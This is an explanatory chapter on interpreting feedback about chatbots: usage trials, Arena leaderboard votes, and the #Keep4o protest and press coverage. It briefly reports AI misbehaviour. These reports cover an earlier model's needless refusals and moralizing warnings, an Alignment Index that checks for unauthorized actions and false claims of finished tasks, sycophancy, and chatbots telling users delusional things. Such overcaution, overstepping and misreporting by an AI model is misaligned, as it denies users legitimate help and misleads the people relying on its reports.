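For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and offered them $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7. Those who spent more time ended up lonelier, socialized less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was modest. The correlation between time spent and change in socializing was −0.22, so differences in time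 account for about 5% of the variation in that change.

This result cannot show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, but the participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more, as hinted by the slightly higher use among participants who socialized less at the start. Adjusting for starting scores helps, but it does not account for events during the study, such as a marriage breaking down in the second week, that could leave someone both lonelier and more talkative. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with MIT, describes these correlations as "not causal".

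The random assignment allows a partial check. People who got the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with it, compared with 4.4 for those who got text. If extra time were very harmful, the engaging-voice group should have done worse, but OpenAI reports that it did not. This is weak evidence, since the difference was under two minutes a day and the voice may have had benefits that offset some harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people lonelier. A better test of whether extra time causes harm would randomize the time itself, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

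Whatever the cause, the people who return most often may include many of those who are doing worst, and counting total visits gives them the most weight. An average across users, by contrast, would barely change if the group at risk were harmed, because the group is so small. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported. If all of them stopped seeing friends, the share of all users who see friends would fall by at most 0.15 percentage points.

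Reporting the average together with the extremes makes such groups easier to notice. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers an OpenAI report that gives the average for teenagers and adds that less than 2% of them use the chatbot for over three hours without a break. The second figure needs a time period to be useful, because 2% on a given day could mean a much larger share over a month.

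### People who quit

The trial's results exclude 61% of the people it recruited. The results understate the chatbot's harm if some of those people quit because it made them miserable, and overstate it if contented people lost interest.

Developers' usage figures also leave out people who have quit, and their number grows over a series of updates. Suppose a developer makes ten updates in a year and each drives away 1% of the remaining light users. By the time it tests the tenth, about 9% of the original light users have gone, and those still in the test have tolerated the previous nine. The developer may conclude that users like the product's direction.

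Changes in who uses a product can also make an average hard to interpret. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* cites estimates from the analytics company Apptopia that daily time per ChatGPT user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between March and May 2026. Users may have lost interest or got their answers faster, or newcomers who stay only briefly may have lowered the average. Time also fell by 14.5% among the top 10% of users, but this doesn't rule out the effect of newcomers, because the top tenth of a larger user base includes lighter users.

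A retention curve avoids this problem by following a fixed group, such as everyone who signed up in January, and keeping people in the denominator after they leave. The curve usually falls and then levels off. The host of BG2Pod showed Turley third-party data in which ChatGPT's curve rises again, because people who had stopped using it came back months later. Turley said that people need time to discover what they can delegate, and that web search and personalization gave them new reasons to return. People who quit after three weeks may therefore come back, but a short test would count them as permanently lost. The curve doesn't show why other people never came back.

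### Long holdouts and surveys of leavers

To measure slow effects, a developer can keep a random group of users on the old version for several months while everyone else moves to the new one. The comparison should include everyone originally assigned to each version, even people who are no longer active. A long holdout like this can show whether an early rise in visits lasts and whether light users gradually leave.

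These groups have to be large. A common rule for the number of users needed in each group is 16 × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the retention rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. To detect a one-point change from a three-month retention rate of 60%, a developer needs about 38,400 users per group. Only 384 of these would belong to the heaviest 1%, which is enough to detect a change of about ten points among them. If the developer is worried about heavy users, it should sample more of them, then weight them by their true share of users when calculating the overall result.

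A holdout could also test how well OpenAI's break reminders work. In its report on teenagers, the company said that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those conversations would have ended anyway, and withholding the reminder from a random group would show how many. But some teenagers would then go without a protection that may work. A developer should never keep people on a version it knows is dangerous just to have a comparison.

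Usage records can show that people left, but the developer has to ask them why. It could contact a random sample of users from both versions who have not returned for 30 days. Suppose 8% leave under the old version and 9% under the new one. About eight in every nine people who left the new version would probably have left anyway, for example because they had finished a course or could no longer afford the subscription. The developer would therefore learn little about the update from their answers alone. It would need to look for reasons that they give more often than people who left the old version.

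The developer has no email address for people who never logged in, and those who left in anger may ignore the email. The developer can send reminders to a random half of the sample, as in Bailey's method, to see whether former users who are reluctant to respond give different answers from those who are willing.

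## Reading votes from public comparison sites

Ratings, A/B tests and surveys of people who quit all concern one company's product. To compare its model with a competitor's, a developer needs feedback from people who have seen answers from both. Public comparison sites, known as **arenas**, can provide it. The best-known site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

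### From a prompt to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any prompt. The site picks two models and shows their replies side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then picks the better model, declares a tie or rejects both replies. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that nobody can therefore judge a model by its reputation. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people can vote as often as they like.

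Arena could rank models by the share of comparisons they win, but a model that happened to face weak opponents would then look too good. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site deals with this. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and e is about 2.718. If the strengths are equal, A wins half the time, and as a rises further above b, A's probability of winning approaches 1. Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so software looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most likely.

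Leaderboards usually convert strengths into the units of chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, then:

A's lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. Leads add up, so if model A is 100 points above model B, and B is 100 points above model C, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared them. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without testing every pair.

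The method has weaknesses even when the voters are typical. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) describes tests in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Arena reduces this problem by giving less weight to pairings that come up often. Chiang and colleagues described such a correction in 2024, and the site improved it in July 2025.

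A more basic problem is that the formula gives each model a single strength score, as if everyone had the same tastes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticizes arenas for this assumption. When tastes differ, the score blends them and gives more weight to people who vote more often.

### Ahead in votes, behind in the population

Frequent voters can distort a ranking. In an invented example, they are 20% of the population but cast 80% of the votes, and they prefer model X to model Y by 60 to 40. Everyone else prefers Y by 70 to 30. X therefore wins 54% of the votes, although 64% of the population prefers Y.

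| | Calculation | X's share | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% | 54% | about 28 points |
| Whole population | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% | 36% | about −100 points |

X is well ahead of Y on the leaderboard, although most people prefer Y. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error on X's lead would be only about 7 points, so the result would look reliable.

Post-stratification could correct the result if the site had data on which group each voter belonged to. But a site that lets people vote without an account has much less information about them than a developer has about its own users.

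The reversal needs two conditions: some people vote far more than others, and their tastes differ from everyone else's.

### Who votes and what they ask

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, but did not survey them. Arena's description also lists students, developers and "everyday users", without giving the number in each group.

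Chiang and colleagues saw voting jump when the site added models or updated its rankings. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers the site's section for models that search the web, reports similar jumps, as well as dips at weekends. These patterns would make sense if many voters follow AI news or work with the technology. Visitors also choose whether to vote, and only about half of the 24,000 conversations in the *Search Arena* dataset include a vote.

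It's also unclear how many votes come from a few enthusiasts. *3D Arena* (2025), about a separate site for judging computer-generated 3D objects, reports an average of 15.2 votes per user, with 3.7% of users casting more than 50. The paper interprets these figures as a sign of broad participation, but they imply only that the 3.7% cast somewhere between 12% and about 65% of all votes. A site could settle the question by publishing the share of votes cast by its most active 1% of voters.

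The prompts cover many subjects. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, think the mix leans towards the interests of software developers. They point to one set of 33,000 prompts with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Puzzles are common too, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". Someone who asks that already knows the answer and is testing the model rather than using it. About 20% of the prompts in a sample from late 2024 and early 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates.

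Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to nearly 16% by December 2024. A model could therefore rise or fall in the rankings because the voters had changed.

There is decent evidence that people vote with some care. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge a sample of the voters' comparisons, checking facts as they went. The experts agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. However, the experts were Berkeley graduate students, who probably resemble Arena's voters more than they resemble the public.

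A different site can attract different people. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena run by the French government. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and 89% of its prompts were in French. Schools and universities use it widely, which may be why science, technology and education account for about a third of the prompts. The site gives French speakers a say they lack on Arena, but people still choose whether to vote on it, and Termignon and colleagues call its rankings "indicative rather than definitive".

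### Why developers tune models to the votes

A high rank on Arena brings a company publicity. Companies that test unreleased models there also get human judgments of those models, and Arena shares conversation data with them. Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses, so the companies it ranks are also potential customers.

GPT-4o did unexpectedly well on Arena after OpenAI trained it on users' choices, which suggests that developers can tune a model to please people in quick comparisons. A company can do this without training on Arena votes, by testing several versions of a model on the site and releasing the one that voters like best.

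### The Leaderboard Illusion and the reply

Singh and colleagues examined data from 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena, which also had an interest in the outcome, responded in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Subject | Claim | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | In early 2025 Meta tested 27 anonymous variants and Google 10. Academic labs tested none, and few companies seemed to know they could. | The testing policy has been public since March 2024. Any company can submit variants if there is capacity, and larger ones build more models. |
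| Selective disclosure | A company can test many variants and publish only the best score, which inflates its ranking. | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. |
| Identical models | Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary chance. |
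| Access to data | OpenAI received about 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%. | Open models account for 40.9%. The site shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. |
| Training on Arena data | Adding Arena data raised a small model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from Arena prompts. | The test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it says nothing about human votes. |
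| Retired models | The site had almost stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired. | LMArena will mark retired models clearly. |

Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. LMArena gave its figure of 40.9% in response to a claim that open models made up only 8.8%, but that claim counted only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for these and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number. On private testing, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, so the earlier policy, though public, was probably unclear on this point.

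The dispute over selective disclosure matters most to the question of whom the votes represent. Singh and colleagues ran simulations in which the best variant scored well above the average, but they give two different figures for the gap, about 100 points with ten variants in one place and about 50 points with twenty in another. LMArena objects that such numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. That's correct, but it doesn't show that the assumed differences were too large.

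A company that picks the best-scoring variant may benefit from luck, a real difference between variants, or both. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would appear about 14 points better than it was, similar to LMArena's estimate of 11. New votes would remove the advantage from luck.

If the variants really differ, the winner will keep its lead in new votes because Arena's voters prefer it. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But the model these voters prefer may not be the best one for the people who will use it, and more votes from the same kinds of people can't show whether it is.

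The training experiment partly supports this concern. The version with the most Arena data did much better on Arena-style questions, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The gain was specific to the kind of prompt Arena attracts. LMArena is right that nobody tested whether human voters would have noticed the improvement.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A company can fit a model to the voters, as Meta did with its April 2025 entry for Llama 4 Maverick. According to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on LMArena, but the version on the site differed from the one Meta had released.

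LMArena called Meta's entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version of the model to the site and changed its rules.

The voters may well have honestly liked the customized model, but it was a mistake to treat their approval as evidence about the different model that Meta released. Even if Meta had released the version they voted for, "human preference" would have meant the preferences of people who visit LMArena.

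### What Arena has changed

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Maverick problem. If a company wants a public score before a model's release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Arena also now lists retired models publicly and labels scores from anonymous testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release.

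Companies can still test several variants and choose the one voters like best without anyone else seeing the other scores. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a firm limit on variants, suggesting three at a time, but the policy does neither.

It has also become harder to tell how often Arena favors leading models. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave extra exposure for new and leading models as an example of how the site adjusts which models it shows. The current version omits the example and mentions only "overall user experience". Arena says it reweights votes so that these adjustments don't bias the scores, but they still affect how much conversation data each company's models collect.

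The change most relevant to who votes came on May 12, 2026, when Arena began counting votes from chats that visitors had started with a single model of their choice, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since March, Arena has turned 10% of these chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. This adds votes from people who came to get something done and hadn't planned to judge models. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

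Arena found two new biases in these votes. People favored the reply on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, in effect:

A's advantage = a − b + bonus for appearing on the left + bonus for coming from the same company

The software uses data on where each reply appeared and which company's model came before to estimate the bonuses from the votes and leave them out of the published strengths. It can't correct in the same way for a voter's age or job because it lacks that data. The results also leave out people who skip the vote, so some self-selection remains.

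Other additions rely less on votes. Agent Arena, launched in June, ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether people download the resulting files or ask the model to try again. The Alignment Index, added in October, checks for failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. An unauthorized action is a defect even if the user is unusual, so it matters less here who visits the site. The mix of visitors still affects how often such failures appear, because different people give models different tasks.

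Arena's votes now also affect some users directly. In February, Arena introduced Max, a service that uses more than 5 million votes to decide which model answers each prompt. Someone who has never voted may therefore get a model chosen according to other people's tastes.

### Paying a planned sample to compare models

Arena's votes alone don't show whether different groups prefer different models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR. For their study, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and asked about their backgrounds. They drew participants from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and paid them £9 an hour.

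Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on each of four narrower questions. The study covered 28 models.

The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups. In simplified form:

A's advantage = (skill of A − skill of B) + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B)

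The group adjustment combines separate estimates for a participant's age, ethnicity and politics. If young people like a model more than other people do, the model gets a positive adjustment for young participants. Petrova and colleagues then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in census figures.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. But the rankings varied between groups, especially age groups. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

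Some of this movement must be chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance would also have moved the rankings of ethnic and political groups, and those moved about half as much, so the age difference is probably real. A site with mostly young voters could put the wrong model first for older people.

Questions about safety gave much less information. Of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, 65% ended in a tie, compared with 10% on the overall choice. The models may have been equally safe, but it's at least as likely that most conversations never tested their safety, because nearly three-quarters were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking. A developer can't conclude from a high overall rank that people found a model trustworthy, and should test safety with situations designed to test it.

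All three HUMAINE researchers work at Prolific, which ran the study and sells access to research participants, so the company benefits if developers decide that open voting isn't good enough. The researchers have published their data, which lets others check the results. But they did not run an open vote on the same models, so the study doesn't measure how wrong Arena's rankings are.

Prolific's participants also chose to sign up for paid online studies, and census weighting corrects only for the characteristics it includes. The study did not weight by education or income, for instance. Its participants came from two rich, mainly English-speaking countries with about 5% of the world's people, so the results can't show what users in India or Brazil prefer.

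Even within those two countries, census weights make the results represent the whole population. A company choosing the default model for a product with mostly young users should instead weight the same answers by its users' ages.

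## Reading social media protest and press coverage

People who complain on Reddit or X choose what to complain about, and nobody counts the users who saw the same change and wrote nothing. Arena, by contrast, asks all voters the same question and counts their answers. Social media complaints can still influence developers quickly. In August 2025, they helped persuade OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o within days of removing it.

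### From a post to a decision

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, made it ChatGPT's default model and took GPT-4o away from most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT filled with complaints almost at once. Some people had lost a working routine, and others missed the old model's personality. One user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes.

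Reddit uses upvotes to decide which posts other people see, so a popular post attracts more votes partly because it is already popular. Ten thousand upvotes is a lot for one post, but 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, so it equals only one upvote for every 70,000 users.

OpenAI's managers use the same sites. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that the Reddit comments were interesting because they showed how polarized users were. On X, users can write directly to Sam Altman, the chief executive. In *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found that 39% of the replies among posts with the hashtag #Keep4o went to Altman's account and another 10% to OpenAI's. The press then carried the story to people who had never seen the hashtag. MIT Technology Review, for example, reported a student's remark to Altman that GPT-5 was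 "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

By Sunday, Altman had said that GPT-4o would return, that paying users could use GPT-5's slower reasoning mode more often, and that ChatGPT would show which model was answering. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) puts the reversal within 24 hours of the launch, perhaps because it counts an earlier promise. Either way, OpenAI had little chance to survey a random sample of users first.

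Each step in this chain selects some complaints over others, and the effects multiply. Suppose equal numbers of users like and dislike an update, but those who dislike it are five times as likely to post. If angry posts are also three times as likely to become popular, a manager who reads only popular posts will see 15 angry posts for every positive one.

### Who uses X and Reddit

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) surveyed 5,022 adults in the United States, drawn from a random sample of addresses. It found that 26% used Reddit, up from 18% four years earlier. Use depends heavily on education:

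| US adults | Use Reddit | Representation ratio on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | about 40% | 1.5 |
| Some college | 28% | 1.1 |
| High school or less | 15% | 0.6 |

College graduates are more than two and a half times as likely to use Reddit as people who never went to college. Men and adults under 30 are also overrepresented on the site.

X has a smaller regular audience. In a separate Pew survey of 5,123 adults, only 10% said they used it daily. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who used X rose from 20% to 24%, while the share of Democrats fell from 26% to 19%. A developer that compared complaints on X from those two years could mistake the change in audience for a change in opinion about its model.

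These figures cover only Americans, who are a minority of ChatGPT's users. They also include people who read the sites but never post.

### How few people write most of the posts

Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site* (2023) matched survey respondents to their accounts on Twitter, now called X. In the months after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, 20% of American adults on the site wrote 98% of all tweets by American adults. The audience has changed since, so today's figure may differ, but Pew had found a similar concentration before the purchase.

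*Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) examined every Reddit comment from 2021. In a typical month, about 10 million people commented. The most active 20% of them wrote 84% of the comments, and about half wrote only one comment. Reddit looks more equal than Twitter here mainly because the researchers left out people who only read. Including those readers would increase the share written by the most active 20%.

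Larger forums are less equal than small ones. Machado and colleagues found that the number of comments in a month, C, rises with the number of people commenting, U, roughly as

C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27

The first term counts one comment from each commenter, and the second counts the rest. A forum with 1,000 commenters would have about 3,100 comments, or about three each. One with 100,000 would have about 840,000, or more than eight each. Most of the extra comments come from a small core of very active people, so a big general forum about a developer's product is likely to overrepresent that core's views more than a small specialist one.

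Anger also affects who takes part. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. People who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were the most likely to post nothing, but among those who did post, people with that impression tended to post more. According to the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, the most active participants tended to be men with a strong interest in politics.

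Chatbots may provoke less hostility than politics, and the link between perceived toxicity and posting is a correlation. If the link also holds in discussions of chatbots, a heated thread about an update loses moderate commenters as it grows.

### What the #Keep4o posts reveal

Lai's study, which appeared at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, is the closest look at the people who protested. Lai used X's search tool to collect the public English-language posts that contained #Keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts.

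Two researchers read every post and developed ten yes-or-no categories from what people had written. Each then sorted the posts separately. They agreed 95% of the time on average, but most categories were rare, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.51. That is moderate, and much higher than the agreement on user satisfaction in Chatterji and colleagues' study.

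Lai describes two kinds of attachment. People with an *instrumental dependency* had built GPT-4o into their work. One called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. People with a *relational attachment* treated it as a companion. Some had named it, and one wrote of a chatbot called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

| Type of post | Number | Share of posts |
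|---|---|---|
| Instrumental dependency | 192 | 13% |
| Relational attachment | 402 | 27% |
| Both (included in the rows above) | 93 | 6% |

About a third of the posts (501) expressed at least one kind of attachment, counting posts that expressed both only once. Press accounts that present the protest as mourning for a lost friend therefore describe a minority of posts, though a large one. Lai also reports that 611 posts fell into at least one of the ten categories, so some categories apparently counted towards neither kind of attachment.

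All of these percentages are shares of posts, and some people posted far more than others. Just over half of the accounts posted once, and together they wrote 14% of the posts. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 posts, or 28%, and one account wrote 79. The published totals don't show how many people wrote each kind of post. In principle, the ten most active accounts could have written all 402 posts about relational attachment, though that is very unlikely.

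Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private disappointment into protest. Software searched the posts for phrases about lost choice and language about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of the others. It appeared in 52% of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and friendship showed no clear link with loss of choice.

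This suggests that some people objected to how OpenAI removed GPT-4o as well as to losing it. OpenAI would meet that objection by giving advance notice or offering a choice of models, without changing GPT-5's tone. Lai's description of lost choice as a "key catalyst" overstates the evidence. People who feel forced into something tend to talk about rights anyway, and the margins of error treat each post as a separate observation even though a few people wrote many of the posts.

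The study can't show how many users wanted GPT-4o back, and Lai doesn't claim it can. Anyone who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post under a hashtag that means "keep 4o". The English-only search also left out protests in other languages.

OpenAI could act on complaints about GPT-4o's removal without a precise count of how many users shared them. One complaint was enough to establish that OpenAI had removed the model without notice, since any user could confirm it. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake, and Turley told Heath, in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that failing to keep GPT-4o available for a while was "a miss". Bringing it back as an option required only enough interested customers to justify the cost, but making it the default again would have required evidence about all users.

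### The 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on February 13, 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) had said that GPT-5.2 accounted for most usage and that only 0.1% of users were "still choosing GPT‑4o each day". Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time the company went ahead with the removal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one of these users, who called the model "a vital accessibility aid".

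OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many users the percentage refers to, or whether they are daily, weekly or registered users. News reports described the figure differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day, which suggests the same group of people each day. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the figure as 0.1% of daily users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that 0.1% chose it on any given day, which is closest to OpenAI's wording and allows for different people on different days.

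If the base was the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2025, 0.1% is still 800,000 people, about 2,100 for every account in Lai's study. Most of those people may never have posted about the model.

Restricted access is a bigger problem. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, only paying subscribers could use it. Free users "have had no choice" but to move to newer models, according to a PC Mag passage in APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*. Since most users could not have chosen GPT-4o, its low share of use among all users does not show that few people liked it.

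A rough correction is possible. Suppose the base was weekly users, everyone who chose GPT-4o was a paying customer, and, for illustration, 8% of users paid:

| Measure | Calculation | Share choosing GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All users, on one day | OpenAI's figure | 0.1% |
| Paying users, on one day | 0.1 / 8 | 1.25% |
| Paying users, at least once in a week, if each chose it on only one day | 7 × 0.1 / 8 | 8.75% |

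On these assumptions, about 1% to 9% of paying customers used the model in a given week, depending on how often each person returned to it. Both figures would change if OpenAI meant something else by "users" or if the share who paid was not 8%.

Even paying customers had to seek the model out, and many people never change a default. Altman posted figures in August 2025 that illustrate this (quoted in Willison, 2025). Before GPT-5, only 7% of Plus subscribers used reasoning models on a given day, although they could pick one from a menu. After the launch, 24% did. Their needs are unlikely to have changed that much within days. The rise shows that usage depends heavily on how a product presents a choice. It doesn't prove that subscribers preferred reasoning models, since the new system sometimes selected one for them.

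The figure also omits people who cancelled their subscriptions when GPT-4o first disappeared and those who used it through OpenAI's API, where it remained available. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some former fans may have been content with the newer models.

The 0.1% figure is a rough estimate of how many people's ordinary day the retirement would interrupt, which is useful for planning it. It is weak evidence of how many would have chosen GPT-4o if everyone could. To find that out, OpenAI could have offered a random sample of free and paying users both models, unlabeled and equally prominent, for several weeks.

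### Which cases reach the press

Reporters look for serious cases that readers can picture and reporters can document. Chatbots save their conversations, which makes documentation easier. Platformer cites a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who analyzed 300 hours of one man's exchanges with ChatGPT. The man had briefly believed he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the exchanges thought he was having a manic episode with psychotic features.

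Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal analyzed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since May 2023. It found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. If "dozens" means between 24 and 100, that is 0.03% to 0.1% of the conversations. OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania falls in this range only by coincidence, because the Journal counted conversations that people had chosen to make public over two years, while OpenAI estimated a share of its users.

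Problems this rare hardly affect an average, and Sharma and colleagues found that affected users may even give a thumbs-up. The press is a good source of defect reports because a newspaper needs only one well-documented case to show that such harm is possible.

Social media protest and press coverage are a poor guide to which problems are most common. If a chatbot with 700 million weekly users gave 5% of them a wrong date each week, and each lost ten minutes, they would lose almost 6 million hours a week in total, but no single case would be newsworthy. The number of stories can also rise while the number of cases stays the same, because once one family has described what happened, other families recognize the pattern and reporters know what to ask.

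Lawsuits are an even more selective sample, because each requires a serious injury, a record of it and someone willing to sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed in November. The suits describe grave harm, but they don't show how often ChatGPT responds badly to a suicidal user.

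### What coverage caused

OpenAI made several safety changes in the same months, and their timing helps show which ones the coverage could have caused. In the first week of August, a few days before the Times and Journal analyses, it added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Those two articles can't have prompted the reminders, though earlier stories might have. The company also had private warnings, including the emails Altman received in March.

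The effect of press coverage is harder to isolate in the Raine case. Adam Raine's family filed its suit on August 26. The same day, the New York Times published a long article about him, and OpenAI published a post about its plans for users in distress. The post promised parental controls, which arrived at the end of September. The suit probably affected the timing, but the company may already have been working on the controls, and a lawsuit creates a legal risk even if no newspaper covers it. The seven suits in November came too late to have caused either the controls or the changes OpenAI had already announced to how its model responds to people in crisis.

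Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the company, such as a dated plan that changed after a story appeared, or staff who confirm such a change. OpenAI attributes the return of GPT-4o to "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users". A company has some reason to exaggerate how well it listens, but the timing supports OpenAI's account, because it reversed a decision it had made only days before.

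The protest also had an effect its participants probably didn't want. Platformer reported that OpenAI began to treat strong attachments to its models as a possible safety risk to consider in later updates. The same posts served as evidence for restoring GPT-4o and for making its successors less likely to inspire such attachment.

### Complaints about an overbearing tone in 2026

OpenAI cited public reaction again on March 3, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. Users had complained on Reddit that the previous version made them feel "infantilized" by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some had cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI replied on X that it had heard the complaints and that the new model "reduces the cringe" (Entrepreneur, 2026).

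OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that the update "directly reflects user feedback". The new model refuses fewer harmless questions, gives fewer moralizing warnings, and uses fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." In one example, a question about the path of an arrow over a long distance, the old model began with a long account of what it could not help with, and the new one asked for the arrow's weight and speed.

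The needless refusals were defects, and a developer can verify them by asking the same questions again. Tone is mostly a matter of preference, and OpenAI did not say how many people had complained about it or where they lived. A count of complaints about "tone" would have combined people who disliked GPT-5.2's emotional reassurance with people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, and the two groups might want opposite changes.

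OpenAI tested a new model on conversations that users had flagged as containing a factual error, and found 22.5% fewer false statements when the model could search the web and 9.6% fewer when it couldn't. This is a sensible use of self-selected reports, because the test measures whether known kinds of failure have become rarer. It can't measure the overall error rate, and it leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice.

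### Checking a protest against other evidence

The easiest check is to count accounts instead of posts. In Lai's data, 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and an analyst can then sort each account by its main complaint. One person may run several accounts, and organised groups can add many more. The search should also use neutral terms, such as the names of the two models, because searching for a slogan finds only the people who agree with it.

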